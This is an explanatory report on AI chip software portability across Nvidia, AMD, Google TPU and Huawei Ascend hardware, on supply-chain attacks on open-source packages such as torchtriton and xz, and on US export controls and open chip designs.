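Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the last multiplication uses those weights to average the values.

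A programmer can write all this in one line of PyTorch, without naming a chip. PyTorch breaks the line into standard operators, and a part called the dispatcher matches each operator with code written for whichever chip holds the data. This lets the same model run on chips from different makers.

The kernel carries out the computation, and its design greatly affects how much data moves to and from memory. For 8,192 tokens, the scores form a grid of about 67 million numbers, which at two bytes each take up 134 MB for one attention head, and a layer has many heads. A simple program would write the scores to memory, read them back for softmax, write the weights and read those back, moving 537 MB in all. Yet with d at 128, the inputs and the final result together take up only about 8 MB. FlashAttention, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2022, processes the grid in small tiles inside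 the chip and never writes the full grid to memory. The best tile size depends on how much memory the chip has beside its arithmetic units, so a kernel tuned for one chip may be slow on another.

PyTorch can also compile a model before running it. It records the operators as a graph, and a compiler merges neighbouring steps and produces code for the chip. On Nvidia and AMD chips, PyTorch's own compiler, Inductor, generates most of this code in OpenAI's Triton language. On Google's TPUs, PyTorch translates the operators into a common notation called StableHLO, which a different compiler, XLA, turns into TPU code (Basile, Ko and colleagues, *TorchTPU*, 2026).

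| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Usual compiler | Inductor and Triton | Inductor and Triton | XLA |
| Hand-tuned kernels | CUDA | ROCm | Pallas |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA, over Google's own links |
| Performance tools | Nsight | ROCm profilers | XProf |

### Where Nvidia keeps its advantage

Only the top row of the table is the same for everyone. Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning the lower layers for PyTorch, and programmers still write the most demanding kernels by hand. When a new open-weight model appears, the developers of vLLM and of SGLang, another serving program, concentrate on making it run on Nvidia chips that day. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AMD's first-day support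 as "passable". TPUs did not yet get first-day support in September. A company that wants to run each new DeepSeek model as soon as it appears has a good reason to own Nvidia chips, even if others are cheaper.

Communication software is harder to replace than a single kernel. In a large training run, thousands of chips must combine their results after every step, and one stuck chip can stop all the others. Nvidia's library for this communication is NCCL. According to PyTorch, its version 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, has a rewritten connection to NCCL that records what happened when a run hangs. A chipmaker that wants to compete for large training runs needs equally good diagnostic tools.

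Moving a model to a different chip can also change its answers slightly, because computers round as they add, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders. If the model does a little worse after the move, engineers have to work out whether rounding or a faulty kernel is the cause.

AMD made switching from Nvidia chips to its own easier by copying much of CUDA's programming interface in ROCm. PyTorch code that specifies a "cuda" device will often run on an AMD chip unchanged. But AMD still has to write and test fast kernels for its own hardware.

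OpenXLA, the shared project that now develops the XLA compiler, instead lets a chip maker write a plug-in for its hardware and reuse the rest of the compiler. According to Google, Amazon did this to make its Trainium chips work with Google's JAX framework. However, a compiler alone seldom produces the fastest attention kernel.

### TorchTPU and TorchNeuron

Google built its internal software around JAX, while most of its potential customers used PyTorch. PyTorch/XLA, an earlier way to run PyTorch on Google's chips, required every chip in a job to run identical code. Basile and colleagues note that PyTorch programs often break this rule harmlessly, for instance by having only one process keep a log, and developers had to find and remove each exception. vLLM later translated PyTorch operations into JAX ones, which caused other problems.

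TorchTPU, which Google developed with Meta's PyTorch team, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. Google published the code on 20 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026) reports that Meta already uses it in key production work on language models, advertising and recommendations. In Google's own training test on up to 8,192 chips, the software used up to 52% of the hardware's theoretical arithmetic capacity. Support for a popular reinforcement-learning framework is still in preview.

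Amazon had announced TorchNeuron, a similar tool for Trainium, the day before. AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* describes it as open source but still in public beta. Amazon also promised to contribute changes to PyTorch that remove code specific to one manufacturer. Smaller chip makers could use those changes too, so the changes may matter more to them than TorchNeuron does.

SGLang lists the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash among those it can serve through TorchTPU, so a company that has downloaded one of them can run it on a Google TPU instead of an Nvidia chip. The TorchTPU support focuses on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and owners of the previous generation must use SGLang's separate JAX version.

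### The same model on different chips

Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300 at the same numerical precision.

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a 20-second response time | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
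| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Wait for the first token at that load | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

In the third row, Ironwood is 5% faster than the B200, but Ibarra and colleagues calculate that it produces 50% more tokens per dollar. This implies that they assume a B200 costs about 43% more per hour (1.50 / 1.05 ≈ 1.43), so most of Ironwood's advantage comes from its lower price. The prices are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a very large buyer would pay to own and run the hardware. A small firm that rents a few chips might see no saving.

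Nvidia won some comparisons. The B200 was slightly cheaper at response times of around 30 seconds. Nvidia chips also led when they used four-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, though four-bit arithmetic slightly reduces answer quality. Nvidia's large GB300 system was about 30% better per dollar at medium response times, using an optimisation that Google had not finished adapting for outside customers. SemiAnalysis sells its cost estimates. Google's engineers also did much of the tuning for this test, so an ordinary customer would probably get worse results at first.

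That tuning took hundreds of hours of engineers' time. Google's *Systems engineering playbook* reports that between April and June 2026, work on the same model made Ironwood 3.1 times faster at producing long answers and 4.7 times faster at processing long inputs. The chip did not change in that time, but a customer who had tested it in April would probably have rejected it. In *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood*, Liang, Goel and Singh report a smaller gain of up to 48% for another model. All these figures come from Google.

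SGLang's developers found a similar effect with Ling-2.6-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) reports that one new kernel more than halved the time for part of the model's work. With that kernel, 16 Ironwood chips produced between 1.29 and 1.77 times as many tokens as 16 of Nvidia's H200s. The H200 is a generation older than the B200, so this comparison is weaker evidence that Google's chip is better.

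Some models run inefficiently on TPUs. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid 256 cells wide, and attention fills it only if d is at least 256. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, d is 64, so attention can use no more than a quarter of the grid. If attention would take 20% of a model's running time at full efficiency, running it at a quarter of that efficiency makes attention take four times as long and the whole model 60% longer. Basile and colleagues recommend designing models with a d of 128 or 256, but a company that downloads a finished model cannot easily change it. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model with convenient dimensions needs weeks of work, while one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels just to match Nvidia.

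Porting a model pays off sooner for companies that spend more on chips. If a port takes 500 hours at $200 an hour, it costs $100,000. If it then cuts chip costs by 19%, as in the first row of the table, a company spending about $530,000 a year on chips would recover the $100,000 in a year. A company with one server at $25,000 a month would need 21 months, and by then it would probably want a different model. If Google publishes the kernels, the small company pays only for its own tests. Sharing the software therefore helps small buyers most, since Google and Meta could afford to port models themselves.

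### Have buyers moved?

Some of the largest AI companies have adopted chips such as Google's TPUs, but mostly before tools like TorchTPU existed. Anthropic had committed to more than a million TPUs by November 2025, almost a year before Google opened TorchTPU. It planned to buy about 400,000 and rent the rest. A company that buys chips on that scale can hire people to write kernels for those chips.

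Meta's use of TorchTPU in production is better evidence that PyTorch support changes decisions. Amazon also cites Deepgram, a speech company that has processed 70% more audio per dollar since moving to Trainium, though chip sellers naturally cite their most satisfied customers.

There is no sign yet that portability has reduced Nvidia's share of the accelerator market, which was about 70% in the spring. Custom chips make up the rest, and their share is growing more because of spending by a few very large companies than because of portability. TorchTPU and TorchNeuron became widely available only in October 2026, so sales figures cannot yet show their effect. Buyers can still benefit from portability without switching from Nvidia, because Nvidia has more reason to lower its price for a customer who could leave.

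Being able to switch between chip companies more easily protects a buyer if one of them fails or raises its prices, but not if TSMC, which makes chips for all of them, stops production.

### Two attacks on shared packages

Most Python programs install other people's code automatically, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store. PyTorch relies on other packages, some of those rely on still more, and an attacker needs to corrupt only one. If a program uses m packages and each has a probability q of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is

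1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a piece of software depends on 200 packages, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18%. Large companies with careful security teams can therefore be vulnerable through a small package that none of their staff has heard of.

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly versions, which let people try unfinished features, needed a package with the same name from PyTorch's server, but the installer downloaded the malicious one instead. It collected information from the user's computer, including files that could contain login keys, and sent it to the attacker.

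People downloaded the fake package about 2,300 times during the five days it was available over the Christmas holidays. Users of PyTorch's stable versions were safe. The maintainers told people to remove the nightly versions, renamed their own package, and registered the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. Anyone whose keys the attacker had collected had to replace them.

The attack on xz in 2024 took much more patience. Xz is a compression program that most Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin had maintained it for years in his spare time. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its creator run commands on many servers.

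Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it on his own initiative. He noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but almost none of the stable versions that companies run on their servers. The affected projects quickly returned to older versions of xz, and Collin released a cleaned version in May.

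The number of people an attack reaches depends on how often they update. If users each install the latest version on a random day once a month, a malicious package available for five days reaches about 17% of them, and one available for 34 days reaches them all. Detecting attacks quickly therefore matters as much as preventing them. The fake OpenAI tool on Hugging Face was available for only 18 hours, so under the same assumption it would have reached 2.5% of regular users.

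### Many eyes and few maintainers

Supporters of open-source software often argue that if enough people look at the code, somebody will spot any flaw. The xz case gives them a good example, because Freund could investigate a program he had no connection with. With a closed program, he could have reported the slow logins but would have found it much harder to identify the cause.

But nobody had noticed the backdoor before the release, when one volunteer and his apparent helper were the only people checking changes closely. Freund found it by chance, and a backdoor that ran faster might have reached stable systems. A widely used project can have few reviewers. OpenSSL encrypts much of the web's traffic, but it had only one full-time developer in 2014, when researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw, which had been in its public code for two years.

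PyTorch is much less of a worry than the smaller packages around it, because Meta, Google and others pay engineers to work on it. The PyTorch Foundation also has working groups on security and test systems, according to its slides. The smaller packages may each have only one or two maintainers, and companies can depend on them without contributing anything.

AI models now let both attackers and defenders search code for flaws far more extensively. But a volunteer like Collin would have to check and fix whatever the models found, and a thousand accurate reports could take far more time than he had.

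### Defences and their limits

A cryptographic signature on a release shows that the holder of a certain key approved it. If the installer had required PyTorch's signature, it would have rejected the fake torchtriton. Signatures gave no protection against the xz backdoor because Jia Tan, a genuine maintainer, signed the bad versions.

PyPI has strengthened the link between packages and their developers. Since January 2024 it has required everyone who uploads code to use a second proof of identity as well as a password. Since November 2024 developers have been able to attach a signed statement identifying the source code and build system that produced a package. The usual installer does not require these statements, so they mainly help companies that check them separately.

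Pinning means naming the exact version of each package to install. The standard Python installer can also refuse any file whose hash differs from one the user recorded earlier, which would have stopped torchtriton too. PyTorch's stable releases pin the version of Triton they need. But a pinned program misses security fixes until somebody updates the pinned versions.

Some teams compromise by waiting a week before installing any new version. That would have protected them from torchtriton and the fake OpenAI tool, but not from xz. Attacks can be discovered even if every team waits, because automated scanners and researchers examine new packages anyway, and the delay gives them time to warn users. A team still needs a way to install urgent fixes sooner, especially now that a model can turn the announcement of a flaw into an exploit within hours.

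In a reproducible build, people who independently compile the same source code get identical files. If an attacker has tampered with one builder's computer, that builder's file will differ from the others. Volunteers testing Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have reproduced over 90% of its packages. Large AI packages are harder to reproduce because they contain code for many chips and depend on particular compiler versions.

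Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Part of it was in the archive that Jia Tan released but not in the public source repository, so everyone who compiled the archive would have got the same compromised file. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the difference. Distributors can avoid this problem by building from the repository, though a malicious maintainer could still hide something there.

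None of these tools would have given Collin a trustworthy colleague. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid for work on shared software since 2022, and Microsoft and Google started a similar programme, Alpha-Omega, the same year. The PyTorch Foundation's members could fund work on the small packages that PyTorch needs. Paying for a second reviewer on each package would cost them very little compared with what they spend on chips.

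## DeepSeek, Huawei and open software for restricted chips

Google and Amazon publish software for their chips to win customers from Nvidia. In China, Huawei has a stronger reason to do the same for its Ascend chips, because the US government restricts which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek has helped by publishing versions of its programming tools for Ascend. If these tools let Chinese developers work without Nvidia chips, they weaken the US restrictions, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a safety measure.

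### The controls on chips and chipmaking machines

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. It tightened its rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, wants them to keep American technology from the Chinese military, raise China's costs and delay its most advanced AI. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to treat AI chip exports much like arms exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

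President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than its Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department used to refuse such sales by default. Since January it has considered each application separately, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The seller must certify that American customers have enough chips and that the Chinese order won't take foundry capacity from them.

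Few H200s have reached China. The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Nvidia later delivered small batches and then stopped. One reason is that Beijing no longer wanted to depend on these chips. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Chinese officials began steering companies towards domestic chips after Washington blocked a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025.

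Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre may also need a licence before it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

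Congress is close to going further with three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then extend American controls to foreign suppliers such as ASML.

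By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. As of early November, the White House had suggested changes to the measures but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

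### What Huawei and DeepSeek have published

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. It includes kernels, a compiler, communication software and a programming language, Ascend C. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN to outside developers, as China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported. In *Ascend* (2025), Huawei promised to publish the kernels by the end of September and most of the other core components in December.

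*Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (The Digital Insider, 2025) explains that Huawei offered only open interfaces to its compiler, which show developers how the compiler works but don't let them modify or replace it. Huawei's September announcement also did not name a licence. The licence for another Ascend component forbids users to publish performance data without Huawei's written consent or to use the software to look for patent infringement by Huawei. Because of the second restriction, the component would fail the Open Source Initiative's requirement that people may use a system for any purpose.

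Huawei also promised in 2025 to publish the specification of UnifiedBus, which connects Ascend chips into large systems. The company says UnifiedBus will soon be able to link 100,000 chips. Linking so many partly makes up for the weakness of each one. Other companies could use the specification to build compatible equipment, but only if Huawei also lets them use the patents involved.

DeepSeek made its models easier to move between chips by writing their kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that began outside DeepSeek and can produce code for chips from several makers. TileLang's adapters for Huawei's Ascend chips appeared on 29 September 2025, the day DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model.

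DeepSeek expanded its support for Ascend with V4, which it released in preview in April 2026. V4 is a mixture of experts, so chips constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that a chip can work on one group while receiving data for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made ordinary use 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. The company tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but published only the CUDA version.

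On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published tools for Huawei's Ascend chips too, including DeepGEMM-Ascend for matrix multiplication and DeepEP-Ascend for sending data between chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, DeepGEMM-Ascend has the same programming interface as the Nvidia version, so developers have less code to rewrite. 龙玥 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”* that DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

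For now, few people can use the two new libraries. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026) reports that the libraries require the newest Ascend 950 chips and that DeepSeek ran its published benchmarks on a kit it does not distribute publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check DeepSeek's claim that several components come close to the hardware's limits.

### Moving a model to Ascend

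A company that wants to run an open-weight model on Ascend instead of Nvidia chips has to do roughly the following:

1. Copy the weights and, if necessary, convert them to a number format that the chip handles well.
2. Install torch-npu, the plug-in that connects PyTorch to Ascend, so that PyTorch calls CANN's kernels.
3. Find or write a kernel for every operation in the model.
4. Divide the model among the chips and replace Nvidia's communication library with Huawei's.
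5. Set up a serving program, such as the Ascend version of vLLM.
6. Compare the answers with those from a trusted version, and test the service under realistic load.

The first two steps may take an afternoon. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how hard the remaining steps were for two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version, which Yu had adapted to read images, took up about 540 GB.

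Each chip had 64 GB of memory. The model's design allowed Yu to split a layer among at most eight chips, which together hold only 512 GB, so Yu had to put some layers on one group of eight chips and the rest on the other. Huawei's plug-in for vLLM had never run the model in this arrangement. It mishandled the data passing between the groups and corrupted the answers without crashing, which is why the sixth step is so important.

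Yu had to make twelve changes to the plug-in's source code and turn off several features that would have made the models faster. The chips occasionally failed under load, so another program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text-only version worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

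Both models eventually worked. The image-reading version matched or beat its reference scores on two tests, so Ascend can run a demanding model correctly if a customer has the engineers to get it working. The study covers one server, an early version of the software and two unusually difficult models. DeepSeek's new libraries might remove some of these problems on the Ascend 950, but they won't help on Yu's older chips.

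### Why training is harder

Chips running a model must hold its weights and some working data, and training also requires them to hold the corrections to the weights and a running record of earlier corrections. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, excluding working data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its weights need 1,600 GB at one byte each, and training it by that method would need 25,600 GB. With 144 GB per chip, running the model takes at least 12 chips and training it at least 178, before counting working data. Chips used for training must also stay synchronized for weeks, so a fault that would interrupt one customer's request when running the model can stop the whole training run.

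Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. At first, the chips did useful work at 11.67% of their theoretical speed. The institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) traces much of the loss to communication, which took 52% of the chips' measured running time. V4's sparse attention, which looks up only selected parts of a text, also left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chips fetched scattered data. The team rearranged the work and rewrote kernels, partly with an AI agent, and raised the 11.67% to 34.22%.

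This was extra training for a finished model. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from trillions of tokens, takes far more computing power. Huawei claims to have pretrained its 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro entirely on Ascend 910B chips, but Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats the claim as not yet validated.

DeepSeek's record of training on Huawei chips is mixed. It reportedly gave up training an earlier model, R2, on Ascend because of unstable performance, slow connections between chips and problems with CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, but does not say how much. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained on Nvidia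 chips and used domestic ones mainly to run finished models. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, when they can get them. Huawei expects many customers to train on its systems in 2027.

### Where shared software stops helping

The useful computing power China gets from domestic chips is roughly

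number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed the software achieves

Shared software can raise the last term a lot. On its own job, the Shenzhen team gained as much as it would have from having almost three times as many chips. But the share can't exceed 100%, and real programs stay well below that, so another threefold gain is unlikely.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, gives a rough idea of the speed gap. To generate each token, the chips must read all the model's active weights, which take up 40 GB for GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter. Dividing the combined bandwidth of eight chips by 40 GB gives the maximum tokens per second for one user, although communication between the chips makes the real figure much lower. The Ascend figures come from *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026).

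| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Limit for GLM-5.2 on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 320 tokens a second |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 960 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,600 |
| Ascend 960 (due in 2027) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 1,920 |

By this measure, the 950DT is close to the H200 and has half the bandwidth of the B300. The Ascend 960 would overtake the B300 if it meets its specification, but Nvidia already sells a newer generation, Vera Rubin. In training, arithmetic speed and the connections between chips usually matter more than memory bandwidth.

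The number of chips is harder to establish because Huawei does not publish its production figures. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China but that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's current price. The US government approved more than five times that number of American chips for China in the first months of 2026.

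TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, according to *Ascend 910*, a page of technical notes. Huawei now relies on China's SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC has to print the finest circuits in several passes on older machines, and every additional pass can introduce defects. A standard formula for the share of working chips is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

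A chip of 6 square centimetres has a yield of 55% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 17% at 0.3, so at the higher rate the same factory would produce less than a third as many working chips. These defect rates are invented, and SMIC's real ones are secret. Publishing more code would not change SMIC's defect rates.

HBM may be an even tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume. Huawei says the 950 series uses HBM of its own design but does not say who makes it. A Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) said Chinese companies had been buying SK hynix, Samsung and Micron HBM on the grey market. Prices of Chinese AI chips rose 20% to 50% in two months, largely because memory was scarce.

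Huawei's new HBM design may also be hard to make cheaply. The manufacturer bonds whole wafers together before cutting them into chips, so it cannot discard the bad chips first. If 90% of the chips on each of five wafers work, only about 59% (0.9⁵) of the finished stacks will.

### Chip controls as a safety measure

Amodei's case for the controls rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. He argues in his July statement for Anthropic that China has limited chip production and so cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He therefore considers withholding chips and chipmaking equipment the most direct way to prevent an authoritarian government from gaining permanent military superiority through AI. He thinks withholding them would also reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing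 the training of models outside American jurisdiction.

Huawei's inability to meet demand supports the first part of this argument. So does DeepSeek's remark, quoted by US senators in December 2025, that a lack of advanced American-designed chips was its "single biggest impediment" (Lokmat Times, *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*, 2025). Sanders, an advocate quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, considers the export controls effective even at the current level of smuggling and thinks location checks could make smuggling negligible.

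The evidence is weaker on misuse. CAISI put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking, and anyone can download it. Amodei attributes much of this progress to distillation, but attackers can use the model however it was made. Even during a general chip shortage, a government could take chips from its companies and concentrate them on one secret military model, which is the danger that worries Amodei most.

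Many critics of the export controls accept that they limit China's computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers such as DeepSeek have adapted by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* goes further and calls the controls a catalyst for China's chip industry. It also says that open models and domestic chips help each other, because people who run the models locally find faults that developers can fix. Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips.

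Huawei launched the Ascend 910 three years before the 2022 controls, so the controls did not start its chip programme. But they did bring Huawei customers who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia, and allowing H200 sales did not bring many of them back. This suggests that relaxing the controls later would do little to slow Huawei, although Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies makes it hard to tell what they would have chosen without it.

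The critics also warn that outsiders will have no influence over a separate Chinese supply chain. But AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that an American seller cannot control what a customer does with a chip after the sale. Washington would mainly lose the ability to attach conditions to future deliveries and threaten to withhold them, which matters only while China still needs American chips.

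### Resilience and control

A Chinese supply chain that did not need TSMC could keep making chips after an earthquake in Taiwan. In the formula from the first section, it would reduce c, the chance that one event stops every supplier. So far, the benefit goes mainly to China, because Huawei prioritizes Chinese customers and ships to only a few abroad. The chain also still uses grey-market memory and foreign chipmaking machines, so it is not fully separate. Under the Match Act, ASML and similar firms would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

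The same independence makes it harder to limit dangerous uses of AI through chips. A buyer needs only one surviving supplier, but a worldwide limit on very large training runs works only if every supplier enforces it. If each of n suppliers enforces it with probability q, independently of the others, the limit holds with probability

qⁿ

When q is 90%, the chance is 90% with one supplier and 81% with two. If the second supplier's government is only 30% likely to cooperate, the chance falls to 27%. Yet the second supplier makes each buyer much safer, as in the first section's example. These probabilities are invented, but the conflict does not depend on their exact values.

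Export controls give China a reason to end its dependence on imported chip technology, so they may weaken US leverage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes the common view that this dependence gives Washington a powerful weapon. China's incentive to end it does not make the controls a mistake, since a delay of several years could matter a great deal if AI keeps improving quickly. Just Security similarly argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

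Open software shortens the delay, and the United States can do little about it. Huawei contributes to PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, which Google, Amazon and AMD need to compete with Nvidia. Trying to close those projects to Huawei would damage software that American companies share, and Huawei could keep using the copies it already has. Factories and memory are easier to restrict. But a tracking system that Congress requires for American chips would provide no information about a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so a limit covering both kinds of chip would need China's agreement.

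## Shared chip designs and joint chipmaking

Better software lets Huawei's chips do more work, but it doesn't increase the number SMIC can make. Other projects share parts of the hardware. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use, and UALink is a shared standard for connecting accelerators. Companies in the United States pooled money and engineers to improve manufacturing in the 1980s, and companies in Japan are doing so today. But a chip has to pass through every stage of production, so even if companies share one stage, somebody can still halt production at another.

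### Who can halt each stage

A design team starts with an instruction set and designs a core, the circuit that carries out the instructions. They describe the core in a language that resembles a programming language. Design tools turn the description into a layout, the exact pattern of transistors and wires on each layer of the chip. The layout has to follow the foundry's process design kit, which specifies what the foundry's machines can print. The foundry builds the chip layer by layer over several months. Another factory then packages it, which for an AI chip includes mounting it beside its memory. A computer maker connects many packaged chips into one system.

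| Stage | What companies share | Who could halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Arm or Intel, for their own sets |
| Core design | Some RISC-V cores | The owner of a private core |
| Design tools | Free tools, mostly for older processes | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens, the US government |
| Layout | Almost nothing | The foundry, by withholding its design kit |
| Manufacture | Research, but not factories | TSMC, ASML and their governments |
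| Packaging | Standards for memory and for joining small chips | TSMC, the memory makers, suppliers of materials |
| Connected system | UALink, Ethernet | Nvidia for NVLink, makers of switch chips |

At the end of May 2025, the US Commerce Department told the three main vendors of chip design tools to stop selling to China without a licence, and it lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Free tools such as OpenROAD can produce a complete layout, but they need a foundry's design kit, and the leading foundries keep theirs confidential. In 2020, Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a kit for a 130-nanometre process that was already about twenty years old. Students can make real chips with it, but nobody could use it to make a competitive AI accelerator.

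Some other bottlenecks are obscure. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasonings, makes nearly all the insulating film used in the packages of high-end processors.

### What a free instruction set provides

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010. It is an instruction set, which defines what patterns of bits mean to a processor. In RISC-V, the instruction to add two numbers is 32 bits long. Fifteen of those bits name three registers, which are small stores inside the processor, two for the numbers and one for the sum. Each register's name takes five bits, so there can be 2⁵, or 32, registers. The other 17 bits identify the operation.

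RISC-V lets designers choose how to build the circuit. A tiny core might take several clock cycles to run one instruction while a large core finishes eight in a single cycle, and the same program would run on both. The standard also leaves some bit patterns free for designers' own instructions, which helps anyone building an unusual chip.

Companies can design RISC-V processors without a licence from an owner, so nobody can cancel their right to use it. A company that designs Arm processors has to buy a licence and may not change some parts of the architecture, as HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions* explains. Arm can also threaten to take the licence away. In October 2024, during a legal dispute, it gave the phone-chip company Qualcomm 60 days' notice of cancellation, but dropped the threat a few months later. Qualcomm has since bought Ventana,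 a designer of RISC-V processors.

A designer using RISC-V still needs a core. Free RISC-V cores exist, but the fastest are usually private, and companies such as SiFive sell them under licences much like Arm's. Customers can at least choose among several sellers without rewriting all their software. The designer also needs a factory to make the chip, and an operating system, compilers and fast kernels that work on the new core. Programmers have spent decades improving this software for Intel and Arm chips.

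Claims about RISC-V's spread vary widely. Judy, in *Washington's chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*, says that roughly one in four new chips uses it and that manufacturers ship nearly 2.5 billion RISC-V cores a year. These figures are hard to reconcile. Arm's licensees ship more than 25 billion chips a year, and one chip can contain many cores, so RISC-V's share of all chips is probably below a tenth. The one-in-four figure may cover only certain markets.

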